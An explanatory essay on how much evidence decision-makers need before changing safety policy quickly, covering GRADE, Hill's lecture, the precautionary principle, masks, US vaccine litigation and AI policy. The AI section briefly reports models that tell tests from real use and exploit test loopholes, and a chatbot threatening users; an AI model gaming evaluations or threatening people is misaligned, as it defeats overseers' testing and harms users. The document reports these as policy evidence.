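# How much evidence to require before changing safety policy quickly, in public health and AI

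## What an evidence threshold is and why urgency changes the question

An evidence threshold is the amount and quality of evidence that a decision-maker requires before taking a given action. In June 2020 the UK changed its standard hospital treatment for Covid-19 on the day of a press release, according to Medical Xpress' *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020). In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers, apparently because of an unpublished report, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). In both cases, officials acted before anyone had published a full account of the evidence.

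Health ministries, drug regulators, the panels that write clinical guidelines and AI companies all set such thresholds, often without writing them down. Each threshold applies to a particular action, so one claim can have several. British officials began stockpiling dexamethasone, the steroid in the 2020 decision, in March of that year, when it first showed potential, and they held 200,000 courses by the time they made it standard treatment in June. The early signs were enough to justify buying a common drug, but officials needed a trial before giving it routinely to very sick patients.

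### False alarms and missed harms

A decision-maker facing a suspected risk can make two kinds of error. They can raise a false alarm, by acting against a risk that turns out not to be real or not to matter, or miss a harm, by failing to act against a risk that turns out to be real. Requiring more evidence before acting reduces false alarms but, in most cases, increases missed harms.

The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off for a regulator that receives 100 early warnings, 20 of them about real risks. Under a lenient threshold, the regulator acts on any credible report, while under a strict one it waits for a confirmatory study.

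| | Risk is real (20 warnings) | Risk is not real (80 warnings) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator acts | Harm averted: 18 lenient, 12 strict | False alarm: 40 lenient, 4 strict |
| Regulator does not act | Missed harm: 2 lenient, 8 strict | Rightly left alone: 40 lenient, 76 strict |

The strict threshold produces 12 mistakes and the lenient one 42. But moving from strict to lenient adds 36 false alarms and removes 6 missed harms, so the lenient threshold does less damage overall if a missed harm is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. A decision-maker who can put rough values on the two errors can calculate a threshold probability, above which acting on a claim does more expected good than harm.

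The same problem arises with treatments, where the errors are adopting a drug that does not work and withholding one that does.

Better studies can reduce both errors at once, but they take time. If little harm occurs in the meantime, officials can ask only whether the evidence establishes the claim. If people are dying in the meantime, officials have to compare acting now on thin evidence with acting later on better evidence. The choice depends on how fast the harm accumulates, how soon the better evidence will arrive, and whether officials can undo the action if they prove wrong. An imperfect study today may be more useful than a good one in a year, but if the good one is only days away, it is usually better to wait.

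### Likelihood, quality of evidence and strength of action

People arguing about urgent decisions often fail to separate three questions: how likely a claim is to be true, how good the evidence for it is, and how strongly to act on it.

Suppose two officials each put the chance that a food additive causes illness at 50%. The first has read several large studies with conflicting results, and the second has only one hospital's report. Another study would barely change the first official's estimate but might move the second's to 5% or 95%. The second official therefore has more to gain from waiting briefly or choosing a measure that is easy to reverse.

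How strongly to act depends on how bad each possible error would be and what alternatives exist, as well as on the probability of harm and the quality of the evidence. A 5% chance of serious injury can justify recalling a toy when buyers can easily get a safe substitute. But a 90% chance of a serious side effect may not justify withdrawing the only drug that works against a fatal disease.

### How GRADE rates evidence

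Most bodies that write clinical guidelines keep these judgements apart by using the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, also uses it. Raters take one outcome at a time, such as deaths or hospital admissions, and judge how confident they can be that the estimated effect is close to the true one. GRADE calls this the certainty of evidence and divides it into four levels. *Protocol for the practice guideline for traditional Chinese medicine preventive treatment* gives the standard wording. High certainty means raters are very confident in the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low certainty means their confidence is limited, and very low certainty means the true effect is likely to differ substantially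 from the estimate.

A low rating means that an estimate deserves less trust, not that the claim is probably false. The rating depends a lot on which claim the estimate has to support, and *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing that claim as a separate step. Evidence can leave little doubt that a drug has some effect but considerable doubt that the effect is large enough to matter to a patient.

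The starting level depends on the type of study. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, part of a series that sets out a simplified version of the system, start randomised trials at high and observational studies at low. Chance decides who gets the treatment in a randomised trial. In an observational study, patients who received the treatment may have been healthier or sicker to begin with, and statistical adjustment rarely removes the whole difference. Raters can then lower the level for five reasons, by one or two levels each according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*:

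- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as losing track of many patients
- imprecision, where the studies include too few people or events to pin the effect down
- inconsistency, where studies of the same question reach different results
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those the decision concerns
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results may never have appeared (a set of small, industry-funded studies should raise the suspicion)

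NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, Australian government guidance, states that raters cannot go below "very low", however many faults they find. They can also raise the level for observational studies if the effect is very large, if more exposure brings more of the effect (a dose-response pattern), or if a known distortion would have shrunk the observed effect, so that the true one is probably larger.

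Study design can be a misleading guide to how certain evidence about harms is. A case series, which follows only people who received a treatment, normally provides very low certainty because it has no comparison group. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues make an exception for harms that hardly ever occur without the treatment. In their example, a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with intestinal bleeding within 30 days and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforation. Among people who have not had the procedure, the rate of such events over a month is close to zero. Almost every case must therefore come from the colonoscopy, so they rank these estimates alongside those from rigorous randomised trials.

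GRADE makes reviewers' judgements visible but does not remove the need for them. For instance, reviewers have no shared rule for how many flaws give a study a high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews with different thresholds: one serious flaw in a review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding, two of seven in a review of red meat, and three of eight in a review of antipsychotics and fractures. They consider a threshold of one or two reasonable and anything higher questionable, but they doubt that anyone will ever settle the matter, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias. Two competent teams can therefore rate the same studies differently, so each should tell readers which rule it used.

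### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE treats the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Under *Core GRADE 7*, panels make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Weak evidence usually leaves the balance unclear, so it tends to lead to a conditional recommendation. But panels also weigh other factors. For *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on childhood allergy, the panel considered patients' values, cost, equity and whether clinics could carry out the advice.

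MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* generally advises panels to avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low. It allows five exceptions, all for situations where the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved the recommendation wrong. One covers treatments that may prevent death in a life-threatening situation, whether the evidence about side effects is good or poor. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull and whose blood is clotting too slowly. A panel can strongly recommend plasma or vitamin K for such patients without waiting for good trials.

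The patient in this example will probably die or suffer severe damage without treatment, and nobody else bears the risk if the treatment fails. An official who withdraws a product from millions of people, most of whom were never in danger, cannot assume the same low regret. The test still applies, but the official has to count what all those people lose from the withdrawal.

### From internal data to systematic review

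A research finding normally passes through five stages before it becomes settled guidance. The stages have no fixed timetable, and the times in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Stage | What it adds | Usual time after the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal data | The investigators, and any committee overseeing the study, know the result | – |
| Press release | The public gets the headline result, with few details of method | Days to weeks |
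| Preprint | Outside experts get a full paper and can check methods and figures before peer review | Days to months |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Referees and editors have questioned the work, and the authors have revised it | Months |
| Systematic review | Reviewers have searched for all the relevant studies, rated them and often pooled the results | A year or more |

An emergency can shorten all of this. The RECOVERY trial, which led to the dexamethasone decision, stopped recruiting patients for that drug on 8 June 2020 and announced the result eight days later in its *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVid-19 thERapY* (2020). By the autumn, a pooled analysis of seven randomised trials supported UK advice on steroids, according to the *COVID-19 prescribing briefing* (2020) from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England. But RECOVERY supplied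 59% of the patient data, so the pooled analysis was a weaker independent check than one might expect from seven trials.

The stage a finding has reached is also separate from the certainty of the evidence. A press release can describe a large randomised trial, and a peer-reviewed journal can publish a case series that would be rated very low under GRADE. But readers of a press release usually cannot check how the trial was run, including whether doctors could have guessed which treatment the next patient would get. Decision-makers differ on whether to act without such details. Given the same announcement about dexamethasone, experts in Singapore set a stricter threshold than officials in London. Eight days after the UK acted, the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Should dexamethasone be used for COVID-19?* (2020) noted that local experts had cautioned against widespread use until a peer-reviewed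 journal published the detailed data.

### The AI vocabulary

Evidence about AI models often reaches decision-makers without passing through these stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of it comes from developers, who have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

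A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable at the time of its release. Its developer tests it before release for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many developers have committed in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Twelve companies published or updated plans of this kind in 2025. An evidence threshold, by contrast, is how much proof that a model has reached such a level is needed before the developer responds.

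In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, even though they had no proof that the danger was real.

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work only for particular requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reserves the term "universal" for those that bypass a model's safeguards very broadly. A report of "a jailbreak" can refer to either kind, so the word alone is little guide to the size of the risk.

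Developers publish a system card, usually at a model's release, describing their tests, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. The card is the closest equivalent to a scientific paper for most frontier models, but the company that sells the model writes it, and journal referees do not review it before publication.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for when policymakers face a fast-moving technology before strong evidence about it exists. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or harmful measures, which may then be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage.

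The first danger includes more than false alarms, because a government can be right about a risk and still choose a measure that doesn't reduce it. More evidence that the risk is real would not prevent that mistake, but evidence about the measure or a way to withdraw it might. The second danger is missing a real harm.

The dilemma is also harder in one respect than the one health officials faced in 2020. Those officials knew that a large trial was running and would report results, whereas AI policymakers have less reason to expect that waiting will bring a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, and by the following June the US government was deciding about newer models. Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes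 in the tests. Waiting can therefore give policymakers more test results that they have less reason to trust.

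## Deciding who must prove what

Better evidence may never arrive, so a decision-maker should choose early what will happen if it doesn't. This default determines who bears the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. That side then has a reason to look for evidence.

In EU policy, the burden of proof depends on the product. Companies must show that a new medicine, pesticide or food additive is safe before they can sell it. For most other products, consumers and the associations that represent them must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Suppose one small study links a substance to liver damage and nobody ever runs another. The same evidence would keep the substance off the market if it were a proposed food additive, but would probably leave it on sale in a product that needed no approval.

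| Decision | If the evidence stays inconclusive | Who has to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a new medicine | It stays off the market | The manufacturer |
| Restricting an ordinary product already on sale | It stays on sale | Consumers, researchers or public authorities |
| Withdrawing long-standing vaccine advice | The advice stands | Whoever wants to withdraw it |
| Restricting an AI model where no law requires approval before release | The model stays available | Governments and outside researchers |

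A government can decide who pays for the research separately from choosing the default policy. For example, it can leave a product on sale while the evidence is inconclusive and still make the manufacturer pay for the tests.

### Hill's differing standards

The amount of proof can also vary with the action. Austin Bradford Hill, in *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture published in 1965, made the classic argument for this. Hill was a British statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, and he was speaking to doctors who dealt with illness caused by work. He told them that scientists should judge whether one thing causes another on the evidence alone, whatever hangs on the answer. People who have to act, however, will almost inevitably apply "differential standards before we convict". He gave examples at three levels:

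- On relatively slight evidence, one might restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy. If the suspicion is wrong, no great harm follows.
- On fair evidence, one might replace an oil that probably causes cancer with one that does not, in a limited setting such as a workplace.
- Only very strong evidence would justify making people burn a fuel they dislike at home, or stop smoking cigarettes or eating the fats and sugar they enjoy.

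The standard of evidence rises with how much people lose if the suspicion is wrong. In these examples, it also rises with the number of people affected and how far the measure intrudes on their private lives.

Hill thought evidence could be very strong without being complete. All scientific work is incomplete, he said, and that does not free anyone to ignore what they already know. He was willing to accept that a hazard existed without knowing how it worked. At a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 men died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with about one expected from national death rates. Another 11 died of nasal sinus cancer, compared with fewer than one expected. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill wondered whether any of his audience would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

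Hill's morning sickness example assumes that women lose little without the drug, and that claim needs evidence too. The loss could be serious for a woman who cannot keep down food or water. Hill also had a separate reason to be suspicious of such drugs. The sedative thalidomide had recently caused severe birth defects, and he said that doctors would surely now accept slighter evidence against another drug in pregnancy. That argument concerns how likely the harm is, while his argument for differing standards concerns the consequences of being wrong. Either can justify acting on a weak study, but a decision-maker should say which one they are relying on.

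Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complained that people cite Hill's lecture almost exclusively for its nine considerations for judging causation, which they treat as a set of criteria even though Hill rejected fixed rules. His advice on weighing costs and benefits gets much less attention.

### The precautionary principle

Hill left the choice of standard to whoever had to act. The precautionary principle is an attempt to write a similar idea into law and policy. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

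The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned this into guidelines for officials. They can invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated the available data, and only if that evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure they then take should be:

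- proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, which will rarely be zero risk
- free of discrimination between comparable cases
- consistent with measures in similar areas where the data are complete
- based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- open to review when new data arrive
- capable of making someone responsible for producing the missing evidence

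A total ban may be out of proportion in some cases and the only possible response in others. Officials can also fund research, warn the public or decide to do nothing.

Measures under the principle are provisional but have no fixed end date. They last as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. A provisional measure could become permanent if nobody does the research, so the Commission wants research to continue and does not accept tight budgets or political priorities as excuses for long delays. World Trade Organization rules on food safety similarly require a country that keeps a provisional measure to look for the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

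Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, rejected the stronger forms of the precautionary principle. One is the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, in which a group of scientists, officials and activists called for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein's short Cato Institute article, *Paralyzing Principle*, points out that such versions cover more than serious or irreversible damage. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objected that every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator that holds back a new drug until it is certainly safe protects patients from side effects but may leave others to die of the disease. A rule against creating risks would therefore forbid both approving the drug and withholding it.

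Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. For instance, they notice losses more than missed gains and tend to assume that nature is harmless.

Most of this criticism does not apply to the Commission's version. The Commission tells officials to compare acting with not acting, and it does not make it a general rule that producers bear the burden of proof. It also tells officials to give public health more weight than economic considerations, but this helps only when the two conflict. It does not help them weigh a vaccine's side effects against the disease it prevents, because both are harms to health.

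Sunstein accepted that regulators need not wait for certainty and that even a low risk may justify regulation, much as people buy insurance against unlikely events. His objection therefore does not undermine the Commission's case for acting early and provisionally and for assigning someone to find the missing evidence. The part of his argument that still holds is that officials must count the risks of the precaution as well as the risks it guards against.

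### Masks and the wait for trials

Covid-19 turned the question of who must prove what into a practical dispute over masks. In early 2020, no randomised trial had tested whether masks worn by the public slowed its spread, and the few trials on other respiratory infections were mostly inconclusive. Many supporters of evidence-based medicine, the movement that made such trials the usual test of a treatment, wanted trials of masks too. Oxford researchers Tom Jefferson and Carl Heneghan complained in July 2020 that politics was taking the place of missing research. Other critics worried that people in masks would feel safe and stop keeping their distance.

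Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the same university, had taken the opposite view in the medical journal *BMJ* that April. She and four co-authors argued that the public had little to lose from masks and possibly something to gain, so governments should act without waiting for trials. A government that waited would, in the meantime, have a policy of letting people go without masks while the virus spread.

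Hill's examples suggest that mask advice and mask laws need different amounts of evidence, though the dispute often treated them as one question. Advising people to cover their faces in shops is only a small burden on them, so fairly slight evidence could justify it, provided that hospitals have enough masks. Fining people who refuse is closer to Hill's example of making people give up cigarettes. Someone could reasonably have supported the advice in April 2020 and wanted better evidence before a legal requirement.

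Later trials did not settle the matter. A Danish trial with about 6,000 participants, published in November 2020, found infections in 1.8% of people advised to wear masks and 2.1% of the others. That result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The trial also measured only whether masks protect the wearer, while much of the case for them was that they protect other people. In Bangladesh, a trial with about 340,000 adults found that promoting masks raised their use from 13% to 42% and cut confirmed symptomatic infections by roughly 9%.

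A 2023 Cochrane review pooled the trials on masks and respiratory viruses and concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then warned against reading this as proof that masks don't work, because the results were inconclusive.

A government that had insisted on conclusive trials in April 2020 might therefore still be waiting. This supports Greenhalgh's point about delay, though it does not show that masks worked well. Jefferson and Heneghan were also right that governments had missed a chance to learn. Officials could have acted early and still collected evidence by introducing masks in randomly chosen districts a few weeks before the others and comparing the results.

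### Withdrawing settled advice

The default is usually to leave things as they are when someone proposes a new measure. The same default keeps established advice in place, so officials who want to withdraw it have to justify the change.

The US government tested this in 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed and replaced all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. That December the new committee voted to stop recommending hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. If the mother tested negative, parents and doctors would decide, and babies who missed the birth dose would wait until they were at least two months old. On 5 January 2026 Kennedy's department cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11,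 according to The Defender's *Children’s Health Defense Will Appeal Rulings in High-Profile Vaccine Lawsuit*.

Supporters of the hepatitis B change argued that a baby whose mother tests negative is unlikely to catch the virus in the first months of life. They also said that trials of the vaccine had followed babies too briefly to rule out later harms, and that several European countries vaccinate at birth only when the mother is infected. For the January schedule, the department relied mainly on a comparison with other rich countries, most of which recommend fewer vaccines for all children.

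Paediatricians replied that tests miss some infected mothers, and that babies can catch the virus from other people at home. About 90% of babies infected at birth develop a chronic infection, which can lead to liver cancer decades later. They also argued that selective vaccination is safer in countries such as Denmark, where the health system reaches nearly every pregnant woman.

The foreign comparison is relevant because it suggests that a rich country can manage with fewer routine vaccines. But to justify withdrawing advice in the US, the government needed evidence that American children would be better off, after counting the infections that the old schedule would have prevented. The demand for longer safety trials was also flawed, because it treated a vaccine that the US had recommended for all infants since 1991 as if it were new. No trial can exclude every rare or late harm, so a fairer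 test would be whether decades of use had produced signs of harm large enough to outweigh the benefit.

Officials should not keep advice that was poorly supported from the start just because it has been used for a long time. If they find that old guidance is based on one small study, they need much less evidence to overturn it. But they should publish what they found so that others can check whether the original evidence was that weak.

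The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 over earlier changes to Covid-19 vaccine advice, and later widened the case. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, issued a preliminary injunction. It suspended the January schedule, the hepatitis B change, 13 of Kennedy's appointments and every vote of the new committee, according to the Academy's announcement, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026).

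Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a newsletter article that welcomed the ruling, gives the judge's three grounds:

- The government had bypassed the committee, although several federal laws tie insurance coverage and other benefits to its recommendations.
- The new committee was not fairly balanced, since only about six of its 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines.
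- The government had given no real explanation for departing from decades of practice, other than that it was following a presidential memo.

McPherson's *A Federal Judge Just Blocked All Of RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Changes* quotes the judge's finding that the government had disregarded the committee's established methods and "thereby undermined the integrity of its actions". All three grounds for the ruling concern procedure and reasons. The ruling does not establish how many vaccines a child should have, and a government that followed the procedure and properly explained its decision might still be able to shorten the schedule.

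Children's Health Defense, a group that Kennedy used to chair, objects that federal law makes such committees purely advisory. Its lawyer told The Defender, the group's own publication, that the judge had in effect required all vaccine policy to start with the committee, while leaving no committee by suspending the appointments. A higher court may find this partly persuasive, but the government would still have to answer the finding that it gave no real explanation.

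Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reported in May that the administration had appealed the injunction. The health department then asked the First Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, to speed up the case. The medical groups opposed this and accused the department of stalling for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. By August, President Trump had responded to a legal setback with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space out the rest, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. His advice conflicted with the schedule the court had restored in March.

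### The same dispute about AI

Where no law requires approval before release, the burden of proof in AI falls on whoever wants a restriction. Some researchers and politicians think it should stay there. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Hill would probably have agreed, since such policies do considerable harm if the suspicion behind them is wrong.

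Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. They gave several reasons why the existing evidence understates some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After the Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Harms that are hard to measure get less study. A good record can also mislead, as with the shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Companies also have a legal reason to stay ignorant of risks, because a plaintiff can use an engineer's written warning against them in court.

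Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. They pointed out that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. A demand for strong evidence is not always a delaying tactic. Hill asked for very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, and he thought the evidence linking them to lung cancer was already good. One way to tell a sincere demand from a delaying tactic is to ask the person making it what finding would change their mind, because someone who cannot name one is probably not waiting for evidence.

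### Rules that only produce information

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* bases its main proposal on a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that the less anyone understands a risk, the stronger the case for process rules that make developers study and report it.

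They list 15 goals of this kind. Most would require developers to document something, such as their risk assessments, security measures or how they would shut a system down. Others would create government AI institutes, protect whistleblowers or let courts compare one developer's documents with those of its competitors. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the UK and the US one each.

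One example is a rule that developers must register any model whose training exceeds a set cost or amount of computing power. Cost and computing power are both poor guides to how dangerous a model is. A ban based on them would be seriously flawed because it would block harmless models and let dangerous ones through. With a registration rule, the likely mistake is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

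Hill's reasoning justifies a lower evidence threshold for a rule like this. A mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, and the information may prevent a larger mistake later. But a rule's burden does not depend on whether it governs what developers do or how they do it. Suppose one rule requires developers to report serious incidents within two weeks, and another requires an outside assessment before release, when the few qualified assessors have a three-month queue. Both are process rules, but the second keeps a model off the market for three months, as a temporary ban would. It may still be worthwhile, but it needs more evidence than the reporting rule.

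Information is also useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and a regulator without the staff to read risk assessments gains little from them. If developers write the assessments themselves, they can be as selective as they are now. For this reason, Casper and colleagues also want independent assessments and published documents, which make the evidence more reliable but also make the rules more expensive.

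They answer two objections. The first is that the 15 goals would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding goals, including risk assessments. This is a good answer for those three companies, but a weaker one for a small developer that has made no such commitment, unless the rules exempt small developers. The second objection is that reporting rules could lead to restrictions later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. That is mostly right, although companies can reasonably worry about how a court will read a frank report.

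The lower threshold is therefore justified for rules that are cheap, easy to repeal and likely to produce information that would change a decision. Many of the 15 goals meet these criteria, but calling something a process rule does not show that it meets them.

The two camps are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complained that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Its signatories have since asked governments to do more, by encouraging testing before release, making large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, tracking harms after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. They also acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to hold off regulation.

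The remaining disagreement is about restrictions. Supporters of evidence-based policy want to know a model's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the danger from existing tools, before governments commit to costly measures. Casper and colleagues respond that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that insists on firm estimates may never act. Neither camp says how likely a serious harm has to be before a government should hold back a model that many people find useful.

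## Calculating how sure one must be before acting

How probable a claim must be before one acts on it depends on how much good the action does if the claim is true and how much damage it does if the claim is false.

### The formula

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. The claim might be that a patient has a disease, that a drug works or that a product is dangerous. The decision-maker can act or not act, and the claim can be true or false, so there are four possible outcomes. The calculation needs only two differences between them:

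- B, the net benefit of acting if the claim is true, compared with not acting
- H, the net harm of acting if the claim is false, again compared with not acting

Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. On average, it does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (B + H) > H. Dividing by B + H gives the rule, which is to act when

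p > H / (B + H)

The right-hand side equals 1 / (1 + B/H), so the threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. B and H can be measured in deaths, days in hospital or money, as long as both use the same unit.

| Benefit if the claim is true, compared with harm if it is false | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| One ninth as large | 90% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
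| 19 times as large | 5% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

The same rule applies to the invented regulator with 100 early warnings. Of the 42 extra warnings it acted on under the lenient threshold, one in seven was about a real risk, which is the minimum probability the rule requires for acting when B is six times H.

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced the idea to clinical medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. They asked how sure a doctor must be of a diagnosis before treating a patient when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derive the threshold from the four outcomes in *The threshold model revisited*.

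The threshold can be very low. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, cite an estimate that treating suspected tuberculosis does 36 times as much good to a patient who has the disease as harm (H) to one who does not. The threshold is therefore 1/37, or 2.7%. A doctor who treated a group of patients whose probability of disease was just above that would treat about 36 people unnecessarily for each one with tuberculosis. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale think this can hardly be rational, because it wastes so many resources. But the 36-to-1 ratio covers only illness and death. If the drugs are expensive or scarce, H is larger than the estimate and the threshold should be higher, which is a reason to correct H rather than abandon the formula.

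A second mistake is to count the same thing in both p and B. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues give the example of patients who have already had a blood clot in a vein. The doctor knows they have the disease and wants to know whether the risk of another clot justifies a blood thinner. The doctor should compare that risk with the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of another clot exceeds 2.5%. For a patient who considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold is 5%.

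Officials can make the same mistake with a suspected side effect. They discount it twice if they give the claim a low probability because the side effect would be rare, and then reduce B for the same reason.

### A cancer trial stopped early

Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007), in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, applied the formula to an oesophageal cancer trial. The trial's researchers planned to enrol 150 patients and compare radiotherapy plus chemotherapy with radiotherapy alone. When they checked the results partway through, 88% of the patients on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59% of those on the combination. They stopped the trial after 121 patients.

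Stopping meant accepting that the combination was better. If that was true, future patients would live longer, but if it was false, some would die from the side effects of chemotherapy without any benefit. H depended on how many patients the combination killed. The best case used the 2% of patients whose deaths the researchers attributed to treatment. For the worst case, Djulbegovic and Hozo assumed that two-thirds of the patients with life-threatening side effects would die, which raised the figure to 12%.

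| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| H: deaths from the combined treatment | 2 per 100 | 12 per 100 |
| B: deaths avoided, minus H | 88 − 59 − 2 = 27 | 88 − 59 − 12 = 17 |
| Ratio of B to H | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Threshold probability | 7% | 41% |
| Estimated probability that the combination is better | 95% | 80% |

The estimated probability is above the threshold in both cases. But in the worst case, the probability could be anywhere from 61% to 99%, and the threshold from 11% to 72%. Because these ranges overlap, Djulbegovic and Hozo thought the researchers might have been wrong to stop.

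Someone who has to decide once, with no more evidence to come, should use the best estimates despite the overlap, and 80% is well above 41%. The uncertainty matters here because the researchers could have enrolled the remaining 29 patients before deciding. Whether they should have depends on how likely those 29 results were to change the decision, and on how many patients would have received the worse treatment in the meantime.

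### Acceptable regret

People often want more certainty than the formula requires, because they would regret causing harm. Djulbegovic and Hozo allow for this with "acceptable regret", the loss a decision-maker is willing to accept if the decision turns out to be wrong. They express this loss as a share, r, of the benefit the decision-maker hoped for.

The expected loss from wrongly accepting a finding is (1 − p) × H. Keeping this below r × B gives a second threshold:

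p > 1 − r × B/H

A finding then has to pass both thresholds. In the worst case of the cancer trial, the ordinary threshold is 41%, and the second depends heavily on r.

| Share of the benefit the researchers would risk losing | Acceptable-regret threshold | Probability needed to pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 86% |
| 30% | 58% | 58% |
| 67% | 6% | 41% |

An 80% chance that the combination is better meets the threshold in the last two rows but not in the first. In the best case, the acceptable-regret threshold is zero in all three rows, because so little would be lost if the finding were false. Djulbegovic and Hozo concluded that the researchers had probably been right to stop.

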